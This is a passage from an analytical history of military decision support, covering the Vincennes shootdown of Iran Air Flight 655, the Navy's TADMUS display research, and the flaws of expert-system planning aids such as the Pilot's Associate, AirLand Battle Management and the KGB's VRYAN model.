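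The third feature, the reassigned track number, is the most disputed. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131 over the ships' data link. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for use elsewhere. By 06:51 a British warship was reporting a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman, as 4474. In the next minute somebody at a console on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The tapes record each of these steps.

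In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, Dotterway (1992) later hypothesized that the captain asked "What is 4474 doing?" without knowing that the airliner's track number had changed. On this account, an operator typed in the old number and reported the movements of an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending and gaining speed, so the crew read their screens correctly but were looking at the wrong aircraft.

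The hypothesis explains the remembered speeds well, because the second aircraft was flying at 448 knots and Flight 655 never came near 445. It also explains the air tracker's figure of 12,000 feet, but it explains the low altitudes much less well. The tapes show the second aircraft at 11,900 feet, and Aegis dropped it from the system about 40 seconds after the operator's brief look. By Fogarty's timeline, that was before the altitude reports to the captain went wrong. An operator who called up track 4474 would also have seen a distance of 110 miles on the same read-out, which should have made him suspicious.

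Dotterway's statistics do not settle the matter either. She divided 18 altitudes that crew members remembered into those within 2,000 feet of the altitude recorded on the tapes and the rest. The first group showed a climb and the second a descent, which she read as a sign of two aircraft. But she had selected the first group for agreeing with the record of a climbing aircraft, so it was bound to show a climb. The second group could also show a descent if the crew members had remembered wrongly.

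Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the same number at the same time. That is true, but it does not rule out a mix-up, which requires only that somebody went on using an old number. Cox repeats the story as fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper from more than five years after the shootdown, calls it one possible explanation.

Poor design clearly contributed to the shootdown. Aegis's range gate made an important error easy to commit, and the system made a climb hard to notice. It also drew the airway on the screen as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, because the airliners he had watched kept to the middle.

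Design is only part of the explanation, though. The air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it increasing, but the adviser never looked, even though the reports he was hearing had turned into shouts.

The admirals disagreed about whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it, because an attacker could hide in an airway and use a civil code, and even a climbing aircraft was still low enough to attack. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty and Crist make the stronger case. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because one sign of an attack was missing, so evidence could still change his mind. A clear sign that the aircraft was climbing might have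 led him to hold his fire again.

### Stress and expectation

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit an American frigate, the *Stark*, by mistake the year before. In April, Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle at sea. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of some kind of attack over the 4 July weekend. The Navy's records would have supported this expectation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to commercial flights.

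Against that background, a single Mode II reply was enough for the crew to identify the aircraft as an F-14. After the hearings, Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that the tactical information coordinator then unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The Department of Defense report cautiously adopts the idea, saying that stress and distortion of data "may have played a major role".

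The crew showed many signs of strain. The junior officer in charge of the ship's own air defence pressed a series of wrong buttons while the missile supervisor asked the computer more than 20 times for permission to switch on a guidance radar. The coordinator thought the junior officer was weak and inexperienced, and began making his own reports whenever the circuit was free.

Rogers never accepted the diagnosis. In a memoir that Roberts quotes, Rogers cites a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" for five or more people at separate consoles to misread their displays in the same way. Roberts takes this to be the team that advised Fogarty, but that is doubtful because the team Rogers describes left the ship ten days after Fogarty signed his report.

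The objection would be strong if the five had reached their conclusions separately, but they shared a voice circuit on which one excited man was calling out a descent. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had formed their views independently. One of the men who described a steep drop in altitude had a console that did not display altitude, so he can only have heard about it.

That October, five psychologists (Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic) testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They concluded that predictable failures of judgement under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. They also asked for more funding for research on combat decisions, and Congress funded the programme that became TADMUS.

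Roberts objects that the psychologists had read only Fogarty's report and the comments of the officers who reviewed it. A possibility that Fogarty had raised became a finding, which then justified a research budget. This complaint about the evidence is fair, but Roberts was not a neutral judge, having supervised Dotterway's thesis, which proposed the rival explanation. The psychologists were probably right that expectation mattered. It is harder to show that stress did, because calm people also misread evidence to fit their expectations.

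Staffing also played a part. Before entering the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in charge of the ship's air-defence team. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk to the task force by radio, which left him less time to look at his console. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on reports from the operators. He still called the change a sound decision and did not think Rogers could have foreseen this result.

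### The captain and the position of his ship

Some critics thought the inquiry began its account too late. Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly pressed Less for a more active role than air defence, and that the *Vincennes* had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of how aggressively Rogers handled it. On the morning of 3 July he took the ship 50 miles from its station towards the Strait of Hormuz, and the commander of the destroyer squadron ordered him back. He turned round again when the helicopter reported gunfire. Cox thinks the Iranians had fired one short burst, probably as a warning. The chase took the *Vincennes* into Iranian waters, and Less did not know this when he gave permission to shoot.

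The public did not learn at first that the ship had entered Iranian waters. Crowe told a press conference that it had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The fuller text of the Department of Defense report mentions the entry in a single sentence, which censors had removed from the version released in 1988. In July 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles published "Sea of Lies" in *Newsweek* after a joint investigation with the ABC programme *Nightline*. As Roberts summarises it, they accused the Navy of covering up a fiasco by an overeager captain and a panicked crew. They also said that Fogarty's team had never interviewed some important witnesses, including commanders aboard the carrier *Forrestal*.

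It is not clear that Rogers broke the rules by entering Iranian waters, although the concealment suggests he did. Cox says he violated standing orders. But the rules quoted in the report allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters for as long as they posed an imminent threat. Fogarty accepted that the boats posed such a threat, because two of them had turned towards the American ships. A sceptic could answer that the *Vincennes* had gone looking for the boats at high speed.

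The gun battle certainly made the mistake more likely. It gave an Iranian fighter a reason to come, and it held the captain's attention until the last minute or so. He kept his own screen on the gunboats and relied on his adviser for information about everything in the air. If the *Vincennes* had stayed on station, Flight 655 would almost certainly have reached Dubai. The captain's aggressiveness may explain why nobody had time to check the report that the aircraft was descending, but it does not explain why men with correct numbers in front of them made that report.

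The official verdict placed little blame on anyone in the Navy. Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist censured one officer, but the version the Department of Defense published shows that the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. The officers who gave the verdict were judging an operation that they or their colleagues had been running, although the verdict does not prove a cover-up.

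### Whether the crew trusted the machine too much

People often cite the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of automation bias. This bias usually takes the form of a commission error, in which a person follows an aid's wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. For the shootdown to fit this description, Aegis would have had to recommend firing, or at least identify the aircraft as hostile, while the crew had better evidence from another source.

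Nearly the reverse happened. Aegis had the right altitude, speed and transponder code, but the crew believed one another instead. The air-defence adviser told the inquiry, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these men and thought them reliable. Crowe defended this reliance on people as necessary because a captain in battle cannot check every report himself. If the crew had trusted their computer more and looked at it more often, they might have let the airliner pass.

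Rogers, not the computer, decided to shoot. He considered it for several minutes, asked a superior and turned a key. The order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy also came from commanders. Crist later said he would have that order corrected.

The label partly fits. The identification supervisor took one reply on one instrument as proof that the aircraft was an F-14, although the main system never linked a Mode II code to it. This comes close to a commission error, but the instrument had not given any advice. It had received a real signal, probably from a parked military aircraft, and he misunderstood where the signal came from.

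Trust in Aegis did more harm away from the *Vincennes*. Commander David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, watched the same aircraft climb. He illuminated it with a missile radar, saw no reaction and correctly decided that it was no threat. Some of his crew had recognised it as a regular airline flight. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed the *Vincennes*, with her far better radar, had the clearer picture. The Department of Defense report lists confidence in Aegis among the reasons why Less, who had no usable live data of his own, agreed to the engagement.

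Both men were attributing a human conclusion to the machine. The radar had measured an aircraft's position and speed, and a member of the crew had called it an F-14. Once an operator had typed "F-14" beside its symbol, the large screens showed that guess the same way as the measurements. Crist wrote that entering the guess in the system had turned it into a "positive, authoritative identification". The only evidence for it from the ship's sensors was a reply picked up by an instrument still pointed at the airfield.

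## The Navy's redesign of decision support after Vincennes, 1990 to 1998

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Congress funded a research programme that became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). From about 1990, the Navy paid psychologists and engineers through the programme to work out what a captain's screens should show. Two Navy laboratories ran it (Riffenburgh, 1991, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*). The San Diego laboratory built a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. The Orlando laboratory worked mainly on training.

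The Navy also had to learn from the attack on the *Stark*, whose captain had thought an approaching Iraqi aircraft was harmless. A display that only made officers slower to fire, which might have saved Flight 655, would not have helped the *Stark*.

### How experienced officers decide

Decision theorists had traditionally treated a good decision as a comparison of options. The decision-maker lists the options, weights each quality that matters, scores every option on every quality and picks the one with the highest total. This takes far longer than a captain has when an unknown aircraft is a few minutes away.

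Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, proposed the recognition-primed decision model, which describes how experienced people make decisions. An officer notices that the situation resembles one he already knows. The resemblance brings to mind what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and an action that worked before. In a simple case, he acts at once. Otherwise, he imagines carrying out the action and, if he sees problems, adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical response. He considers one option at a time and seldom compares two.

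When the facts conflict, people build a story that would explain them all. Psychologists had found that jurors do this with trial evidence.

Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, checked whether this was true of Aegis crews. They interviewed 31 experienced people about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was going on. The officers made 87 per cent of these judgements by feature matching, which means recognising a familiar pattern, and 12 or 13 per cent by building a story (later papers round the figure differently). The other 80 decisions were about what to do, and the officers generated and compared several options in only about 5 per cent of them. Most of the 80 were steps to get more information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position, rather than final choices.

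These figures depend on people's memories of incidents and on how analysts classified them. They show how often officers rely on recognition, but not how often it is right. *Distributed Decision Making*, a National Academies report, says that designers of defence systems need to know when pattern matching misleads people. The men who mistook the airliner for an F-14 in July 1988 were also matching features, and a display that speeds up recognition can also speed up this kind of mistake.

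### The errors the designers set out to prevent

Before building anything, the San Diego team watched six pairs of officers use a simulation of the existing displays (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996, *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*). Each pair worked through four 25-minute scenarios with 11 to 14 contacts that deserved attention. On average they took only half the actions that the rules of engagement required. They forgot which aircraft they had warned, or warned aircraft that were still inside their own country's airspace. They also recalled track 7003 as 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had.

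The researchers deliberately made the scenarios crowded and ambiguous, so the error rate does not apply to an ordinary watch. But the officers were experienced and not under fire, so it is hard to attribute such mistakes to panic or a weak crew. The researchers blamed limited memory and attention, because officers had to subtract altitude readings in their heads to tell whether contacts were climbing or descending, and had to do this for three or four contacts at once.

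### What the prototype showed

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six panels:

| Panel | What it showed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | One contact's course, speed, altitude and so on, clearly labelled | Misreading a number |
| Track history | A graph of the contact's altitude and distance over time, with both sides' weapon ranges | Missing or reversing a change in altitude |
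| Response manager | Planned actions, and the distances at which to take them | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current assessment, with its assumptions | Clinging to the first explanation |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing how well the contact fitted known threats | Judging by too few features |
| Priority list and alerts | Contacts in order of urgency | Fixing on one contact and missing another |

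The track history showed altitude as a line that rose or fell, so operators no longer had to subtract one reading from another. The prototype's second version, DSS-2, also had an arrow in each contact's read-out that showed whether the contact was climbing, descending or flying level. The arrow provided much of what Crowe had asked for after the shootdown.

The evidence panel was for cases that did not fit a pattern. In an invented example, an aircraft has left a military airfield and is flying towards the ship without answering the radio. If the current assessment is "threat", the panel lists those three facts in its favour. Against it, the panel lists a steady climb, a civil transponder code and the absence of fighter radar. It then lists the assumptions an officer must accept to believe the assessment, such as that the aircraft carries a weapon and that its pilot has heard the warnings.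 An assumption can suggest a check, such as sending a friendly aircraft to look. The officer can also select "non-threat" and see what he would have to assume then.

The design addresses people's known tendency to settle on an explanation early and then discount whatever contradicts it. But it cannot correct evidence that is wrong from the start. If an operator attributes a parked fighter's military transponder reply to an airliner, the panel will list the reply as evidence of a threat.

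### Supporting judgement or automating it

The designers decided that the prototype should "support rather than aid (automate) decision making" (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*). It was meant to present the ship's existing data in a more useful form and leave as much of the decision making as possible to the officers.

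Hutchins and colleagues explain the choice by contrasting two kinds of display. A command display gives the user an instruction without the reasons for it, while a status display only shows the situation. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out the reasons, and most would want to know them before killing anyone. Earlier research had found that people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays. Officers who tried early versions of the prototype also asked for the raw data behind any decision to fire.

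The prototype did not strictly follow this principle. It labelled each contact a threat or a non-threat, ranked the contacts by urgency and prompted officers to take the next planned action. The designers left the decision to shoot with the officers but used the computer for the initial classification of which aircraft were dangerous. The evidence panel let officers inspect the basis for that classification, which is an advantage over a label alone, provided that somebody has time to read it.

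### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, focusing on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

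They also talked less, and the clearest drop was in messages passing on sensor data, which officers could now read for themselves. The paper's abstract describes fewer communications to clarify the situation, but its results section reports no overall difference in that category. Within that category, officers asked less about speed, altitude and electronic signals, but as much as before about a contact's position on the map, which the prototype did not help with. The share of talk devoted to critical contacts did not change significantly.

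The prototype made no difference to how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Morrison and colleagues suggest that these steps are provocative, and that a captain with a good picture of events might reasonably hold back. They may be right, but it is safer to count this as a null result, because they could just as easily have attributed an increase to better compliance with the rules of engagement.

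The sample was small, and the statistics suggest that the researchers treated 16 sets of measurements from only eight teams as independent, which would make the results look firmer than they are. The prototype's designers also ran the test. They did not have the resources to test the panels separately, so nobody can tell from the results whether the evidence panel helped. Officers looked most often at the track summary, the track history and the response manager. They rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the test did not measure whether it had that effect.

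The most important gap is that Morrison and colleagues do not report the number of mistaken attacks, which the programme existed to prevent. They would probably have learnt little from a count, since the earlier trial had produced only two improper engagements in 24 runs, both of Mirage fighters that officers fired on without completing the required steps. The experiment is decent evidence that better displays help officers notice danger sooner, but not that a crew with the prototype would have been less likely to shoot down an airliner.

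### What reached the ships

DSS-2 was still a prototype in September 1998, when *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested it on 12 naval officers without training them. The target was for at least 90 per cent of them to complete each task, and they missed it on 10 of the 23 tasks. Half failed to identify which contacts were potential threats, partly because the display marked threats in yellow and officers expected red. Most mistook the track-history panel for a list of the ship's own weapons. One called the display "cluttered, overwhelming". All 12 nevertheless said they enjoyed using it and thought it a significant step forward. Training would have prevented much of the confusion, and the officers in the earlier experiment had received some, but a display for emergencies should not need much explanation.

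Schmorrow wrote that the Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship for 1999. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training on Team Decision Making*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, reports that the display was still in a laboratory that June, running beside a combat simulator but unable to exchange data with it. The three researchers were preparing a final comparison of eight teams that had both the display and special training with eight that had neither.

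The displays that the Navy put on ships have a documented origin outside TADMUS. *A Decade of Prototype Displays*, by Sunday and Duhon, traces much of the Aegis display, and those of two other combat systems, to prototypes that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built between the late 1980s and 2000. Ideas may well have passed between the laboratory and TADMUS, but there is no good basis for crediting TADMUS with a display in service.

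Its training work came closer to being used in the fleet. In one method, a team reviewed its own communication and mutual support after each exercise. Johnston and colleagues report that a separate programme refined this method for instructors aboard ship. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer, developed as the Navy moved more of its training onto ships. Training was probably easier to adopt because it did not require changes to a warship's combat system.

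### Too much to read

The strongest objection to the San Diego design is that presenting data well does not help an officer who has too much of it to look at. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that a full judgement of one aircraft draws on about 12 kinds of information, so 14 contacts would involve 168 items, many of them changing. Most of the prototype's panels described one contact at a time, so the officer had to choose the right contact and then look at its data, which the adviser on the *Vincennes* had not done.

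The prototype's priority list meant that a computer was directing the officers' attention. If the list ranked a dangerous aircraft twelfth, even an excellent graph of its altitude would be of little use. Officers in the experiment asked for a longer list and the power to overrule its rankings. Liebhaber and Feher reported in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) that experienced Navy personnel had found the ranking method "overly simplistic". By then a typical combat centre had more than 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, and crews still wrote critical data on a whiteboard or notepad.

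The arrow and the graph still help, despite the objection, because they take less attention than mental subtraction. But the objection is a reason to doubt that all the judgement can be left to people. When there are more contacts than officers can examine, somebody has to write a rule for what they see first, so it matters how good that rule is and whether the officers can see and change it.

Liebhaber and Feher accordingly returned to a rule-based program. In the studies they summarise, officers used between 6 and 13 of 18 possible cues, beginning with the aircraft's origin and its transponder reply. An officer decided early what type of aircraft he was probably looking at. When later data did not fit, he found a way to accommodate them rather than switch to another type. The program followed the same steps. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to its threat rating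 and 500 knots added 1.8. Liebhaber and Feher recommended showing the result as "high", "medium" or "low", because officers thought a number implied more precision than the judgement had.

The program's ratings correlated fairly well with those of 17 experienced officers (0.71, where 1 is perfect). But the researchers compared the program's ratings with officers' opinions, not with what the aircraft turned out to be. If officers tend to explain away evidence that contradicts their first impression, a program's ratings can match theirs and still be wrong about the aircraft.

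## Planning aids that broke outside their rules, 1979 to 1999

The Navy's threat-rating program judged one aircraft at a time and considered 18 kinds of cue. A program that helps plan a battle or combat mission has to allow for terrain, weather, fuel, the state of its own side's forces and an enemy who is also making plans. Nobody can write a rule for every combination. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, who are engineering and aviation researchers, attribute brittleness to this gap, because a program's knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real task.

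The planning aids of the period went wrong in different ways, and more rules would have fixed only some of the faults.

### Five expert systems in one cockpit

The Pilot's Associate, DARPA's adviser for fighter pilots, consisted of five expert systems working together (Banks and Lizza, *Pilot's Associate*, 1991). One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another assessed the state of the aircraft. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan prepared before take-off. The fifth system handled communication with the pilot. Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project and Lizza was the project's manager, so they knew its faults well and had some reason to describe them gently.

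Two groups of contractors began building the system in 1986, according to the Good Science Project. Lockheed led the work on air combat, with $13.2 million from DARPA, and McDonnell Aircraft led the work on attacking ground targets, with $8.8 million. Each agreed to cover half the development costs, hoping to gain an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version completed a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. Thirty minutes of flight took three hours to compute. This caused little concern because the planners were counting on faster computers, which did arrive.

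A problem that was harder to fix appeared when Lockheed combined the expert systems. Each had its own objective, and together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. In a hypothetical case, a missile is approaching and the tactics planner recommends a hard turn at full power. The mission planner calculates that this would leave too little fuel to reach the target, and recommends holding course at an economical speed. Every rule in both planners may be correct, but the program has no rule for choosing between the two recommendations, and the right choice depends on what the pilot is trying to achieve at that moment.

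Lockheed's remedy was a "plan and goal graph", which linked actions to the plans they might serve, and plans to goals. The program used the graph to infer what the pilot wanted so that its advice would fit. This should help whenever the pilot is following a plan in the graph. It is harder to interpret a pilot who is improvising, which pilots are most likely to do when they most need help.

The other weakness was in handling uncertainty. A demonstration in November 1989 included reasoning from less perfect sensor data, but two years later Banks and Lizza still listed reasoning under uncertainty among the areas where too little research existed to build what the Air Force wanted. They also said that nobody had good techniques for verifying such a system. The program could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the aircraft's relative positions afterwards. This is a serious fault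 in a chain of expert systems, because the tactics planner relies on the situation assessor's output. If the assessor mistakes the manoeuvre, the planner will apply sound tactical rules to the wrong situation.

The Good Science Project argues that the Pilot's Associate largely served its purpose of showing researchers what technology was missing. Banks and Lizza likewise wrote that the programme had aimed to exert a "pull on the technology base". That is a fair defence of DARPA's spending, but a convenient one, because a project can hardly fail if the obstacles it meets count as results. The Pilot's Associate did fail by the standard of the Air Force, which had hoped after the 1988 demonstration to put a working system in aircraft within three years.

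### How AirLand Battle Management found a route

The Army's counterpart was AirLand Battle Management, a joint project with DARPA. *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning* (Wedlake and Hirschberg, 1991) describes cooperating expert systems for planning manoeuvre and fire support, with tools that would let soldiers add knowledge themselves.

By 1992 the prototype had two main advisers, MET4 and FITE, which are outlined in *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2* (McKeown, 1994). MET4 analysed the ground, the enemy's probable courses of action and the condition of friendly units, and alerted the staff when an operation departed from its orders. FITE helped the staff to develop courses of action, play them through against the enemy and compare them. The Army Research Institute, which employs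 psychologists to study how soldiers work, ran six assessments of this interim version.

The most revealing of them concern avenues of approach. An avenue of approach is a route wide enough for a force of a given size to reach its objective, and much of a course of action depends on which avenues exist. In a companion report with the same main title, McKeown explains how the program found one:

1. It took a digital map that classed ground as "go", "slow-go" or "no-go" for vehicles, and drew a boundary around each dense patch of no-go ground. It ignored small isolated patches.
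2. It drew the shortest line between each patch and its neighbours. These lines marked the gaps through which a force might pass.
3. It rejected any gap narrower than the minimum frontage that doctrine gave for the force. If a brigade needed 3 kilometres, a gap of 2.9 kilometres was too narrow unless the user allowed 100 metres of leeway.
4. Starting from one end, it extended the route through whichever gap gave the shortest estimated travel time to the objective. It remembered the alternatives and went back to them if it reached a dead end.

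If a whole brigade would not fit on one route, the program could look for separate routes for its battalions and average them into a single line. If two routes pass on opposite sides of a hill, their average may run over the top of it.

This is a reasonable way to search a map, and its doctrinal numbers came from an Army staff manual, but the assumptions behind them caused problems. The travel times were for mechanised forces moving by day and not under fire. The standards for go and no-go ground came from operations in Germany. The settings described only American forces, although intelligence staffs also have to predict the enemy's avenues of approach. The map left out roads, bridges and the actual positions of rivers, and one officer remarked that forces appeared able to cross water "at will".

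Six officers with an average of 15 years' service evaluated the tool. They found that its routes wandered, because the program always aimed for the midpoint of a gap. In the example they saw, this rule sent the route straight across no-go ground, although passable ground was nearby. One officer thought the route made no sense about a third of the time. McKeown concluded that the tool was "not adequate for use at this time".

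The officers liked the program's coloured terrain overlays, but they thought a planner who drew an avenue by hand using the overlays would generally do better than the program.

Their opinions of the overlays and map queries are in McKeown's other report, which covers 19 terrain tools. The same six officers rated four as usable and four as unusable, with the rest in between. The best four answered plain factual questions:

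- how far it is along a path;
- how high a given point is;
- which areas lie within which bands of height;
- where vehicles can move across country.

The worst was a query for gaps between no-go areas, the kind of gap the route-finder sent brigades through. McKeown asked only whether the information and its format were usable, so a good rating doesn't show whether the advice based on that information was tactically sound.

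### When two per cent more forest decides the plan

Once the staff had several avenues, another tool ranked them. In a third report of the series, Riedel, McKeown and colleagues (1994) asked three officers and a specialist in decision analysis to examine this tool. It scored each avenue on 13 measurements, such as its length and the share of it that was forested. The best avenue on each measurement scored 1, the worst scored 0, and any others fell in between. The tool then multiplied each score by a weight the user had chosen to reflect that measurement's importance, and added up the results.

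Suppose that avenue A is 5 miles long and 20 per cent forested, while avenue B is 20 miles long and 22 per cent forested. The commander wants concealment, so the user gives forest a weight of 7 and a short route a weight of 3:

- Avenue A: (0 × 7) + (1 × 3) = 3
- Avenue B: (1 × 7) + (0 × 3) = 7

The tool recommends a route four times as long for a difference of 2 percentage points in forest cover. Nobody on the ground would notice that difference, and it might not exist, because the tool estimated forest cover from a grid of about 100 points. Asking the user how much the actual difference matters would fix this, because he would then weigh 2 points of forest against 15 miles of road instead of "forest" against "length" in general.

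The tool also counted some measurements more than once. Length entered the total under four different headings, so its actual weight differed from what the screen showed. The tool measured room for manoeuvre by an avenue's total area, so a long, narrow corridor could outscore a short, wide one. It also left out bridges, which one of the officers called a "fatal flaw" because tanks cannot use an avenue whose bridges will not bear them. The method had no way to rule an avenue out, so good scores on other measures could hide a problem such as a weak bridge.

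Perhaps the tool's most dangerous feature was how it defined "best". When the user's own force was defending, the tool ranked first the avenue of approach that he would like the enemy to take. An intelligence officer normally wants to know which avenue the enemy will prefer, and the tool would tend to rank that one last. An officer in a hurry could easily read the list the wrong way round and defend the wrong avenue.

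The officers also found that the program often departed from the doctrine it was supposed to embody. They had learnt to judge ground by observation, cover, obstacles, key terrain and room to move. The program regrouped these under headings of its own, such as "vulnerability", and left out key terrain. It counted slopes steeper than 5 per cent as a hindrance, although doctrine treats slopes of up to 30 per cent as good for movement.

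The program's reliance on German standards is an example of brittleness, because those standards would be sound in Bavaria but misleading in a desert, where the program would draw its route just as promptly. The scoring fault is instead a mistake in the rules and would appear anywhere. A staff needs to know which kind of fault it is facing, since it can avoid the first by using the program only on terrain that suits its standards.

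The evidence is limited because only three or six officers took part, and they worked from briefings, slides and colour prints without using the running software. The institute was also looking for faults while Lockheed could still correct them, so its reports are not a verdict on the finished system. But most of the faults, such as the lack of bridges on the map, are visible in the design itself, so a small sample is enough to establish them.

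### Trying to write enough rules

If brittleness comes from missing knowledge, one answer is to add much more. DARPA spent $34 million over three years, ending in fiscal year 1999, on its High Performance Knowledge Bases project, which sought ways to build knowledge bases of about a million rules or facts quickly and reuse them across tasks.

The project's leaders argued that specialised programs fail because they lack common sense. For example, a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters is useless for evacuating civilians if it contains no information about evacuations. With some general knowledge of people and aircraft, it might produce a rough answer. One team therefore built on Cyc, a general knowledge base that had taken 13 years to write and held nearly a million statements, such as "a person cannot be in two places at once".

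DARPA tested the programs in 1998 on new problems that resembled the practice examples. One "battlespace" problem concerned damage to roads. For example, an air force might bomb a bridge to stop an armoured battalion, but the bridge would be a poor target if the battalion could ford the river a mile away. The program received a description of the damage, the river and its banks, and the enemy's engineering equipment. It had to work out how the enemy would get across, what steps that would take, how long each would last and when traffic could move again.

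Four teams entered, and the evaluators compared their programs' answers with those of human experts. The University of Southern California's program attempted every problem and made some mistakes, while George Mason University's attempted fewer and got more of them right. The evaluators judged that both performed at expert level, and programs occasionally earned bonus points for beating the experts' answers.

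The George Mason result is the best evidence that adding more knowledge can work. In two weeks the team expanded its knowledge base from 11,841 simple statements to 20,324. The share of problems the system could attempt rose from 47.5 to 80 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The officers at the Army War College had expected to write about 20 rules in their first year. The figures are not directly comparable, because a planning rule holds far more than one statement, but the tools had clearly improved.

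The California team doubted that this could continue, because new knowledge changes the meaning of what is already in a program. Adding knowledge about clearing mines, for instance, means rechecking everything about fording rivers, since the banks may be mined. The number of such connections grows faster than the number of facts, so each addition takes longer to check. George Mason's team thought a program could grow without losing accuracy. Two weeks of growth in one narrow field was too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

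Broad coverage also took a lot of work. To answer a separate set of questions about a political crisis in the Persian Gulf, one team added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 statements to Cyc. On the first batch of new questions, the two competing systems gave fully correct answers to roughly 60 per cent of those they attempted.

A more basic limitation of the bridge problem was that its imaginary enemy used American engineering equipment and followed American manuals, because the project was unclassified. Those manuals were also the developers' main source of knowledge, so the test could show whether a program had enough rules, but not what would happen if the enemy did something that was in no manual.

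Another problem tested how well programs could interpret an enemy division's movements. The data came from a simulation with 1,848 military vehicles, 7,666 civilian ones and nearly 1.8 million position reports. Three teams' programs found between 64 and 85 per cent of the 726 military convoys. They were much worse at recognising the sites the convoys travelled between. They detected roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the sites, but identified a site's type correctly, or nearly so, only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The figure for site types slightly understates the programs' accuracy, because the evaluators marked every team on every type and some teams had attempted only a few.

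Stopped vehicles show that a site exists, but telling a command post from an artillery position takes other information, which the simulated movements may have been too random to supply. No human analyst attempted the task, so nobody knows what a good score would have been. The result is sobering because the conditions were so favourable. Every vehicle carried a number that identified it without error, and the intelligence analysts who explained to the developers how an enemy behaves had also scripted the enemy's behaviour.

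### The KGB's measure of the balance of power

A KGB computer model raises the separate question of who chooses the facts that go in. In early 1981 the agency's foreign intelligence directorate used a program written several years earlier to estimate world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. According to the CIA (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert that year for a surprise American nuclear attack and began a collection effort known as RYAN to look for signs of one.

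The fullest American description of the model is in a secret 1990 review, since declassified, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). According to the review, a special KGB unit ran the program, which the review calls VRYAN. The program was supposed to measure objectively the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides, and to warn if Soviet strength fell so far behind that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be considered. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped decide when to launch a nuclear war* quotes the review's statement that the model drew on "over 40,000 weighted elements" and its judgement that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare.

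A total of 40,000 weighted items is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose the items and the weights. An official who already believes that his country is falling behind may well give the most weight to the fields where it is. The total will then confirm his belief and make it seem more precise than it was.

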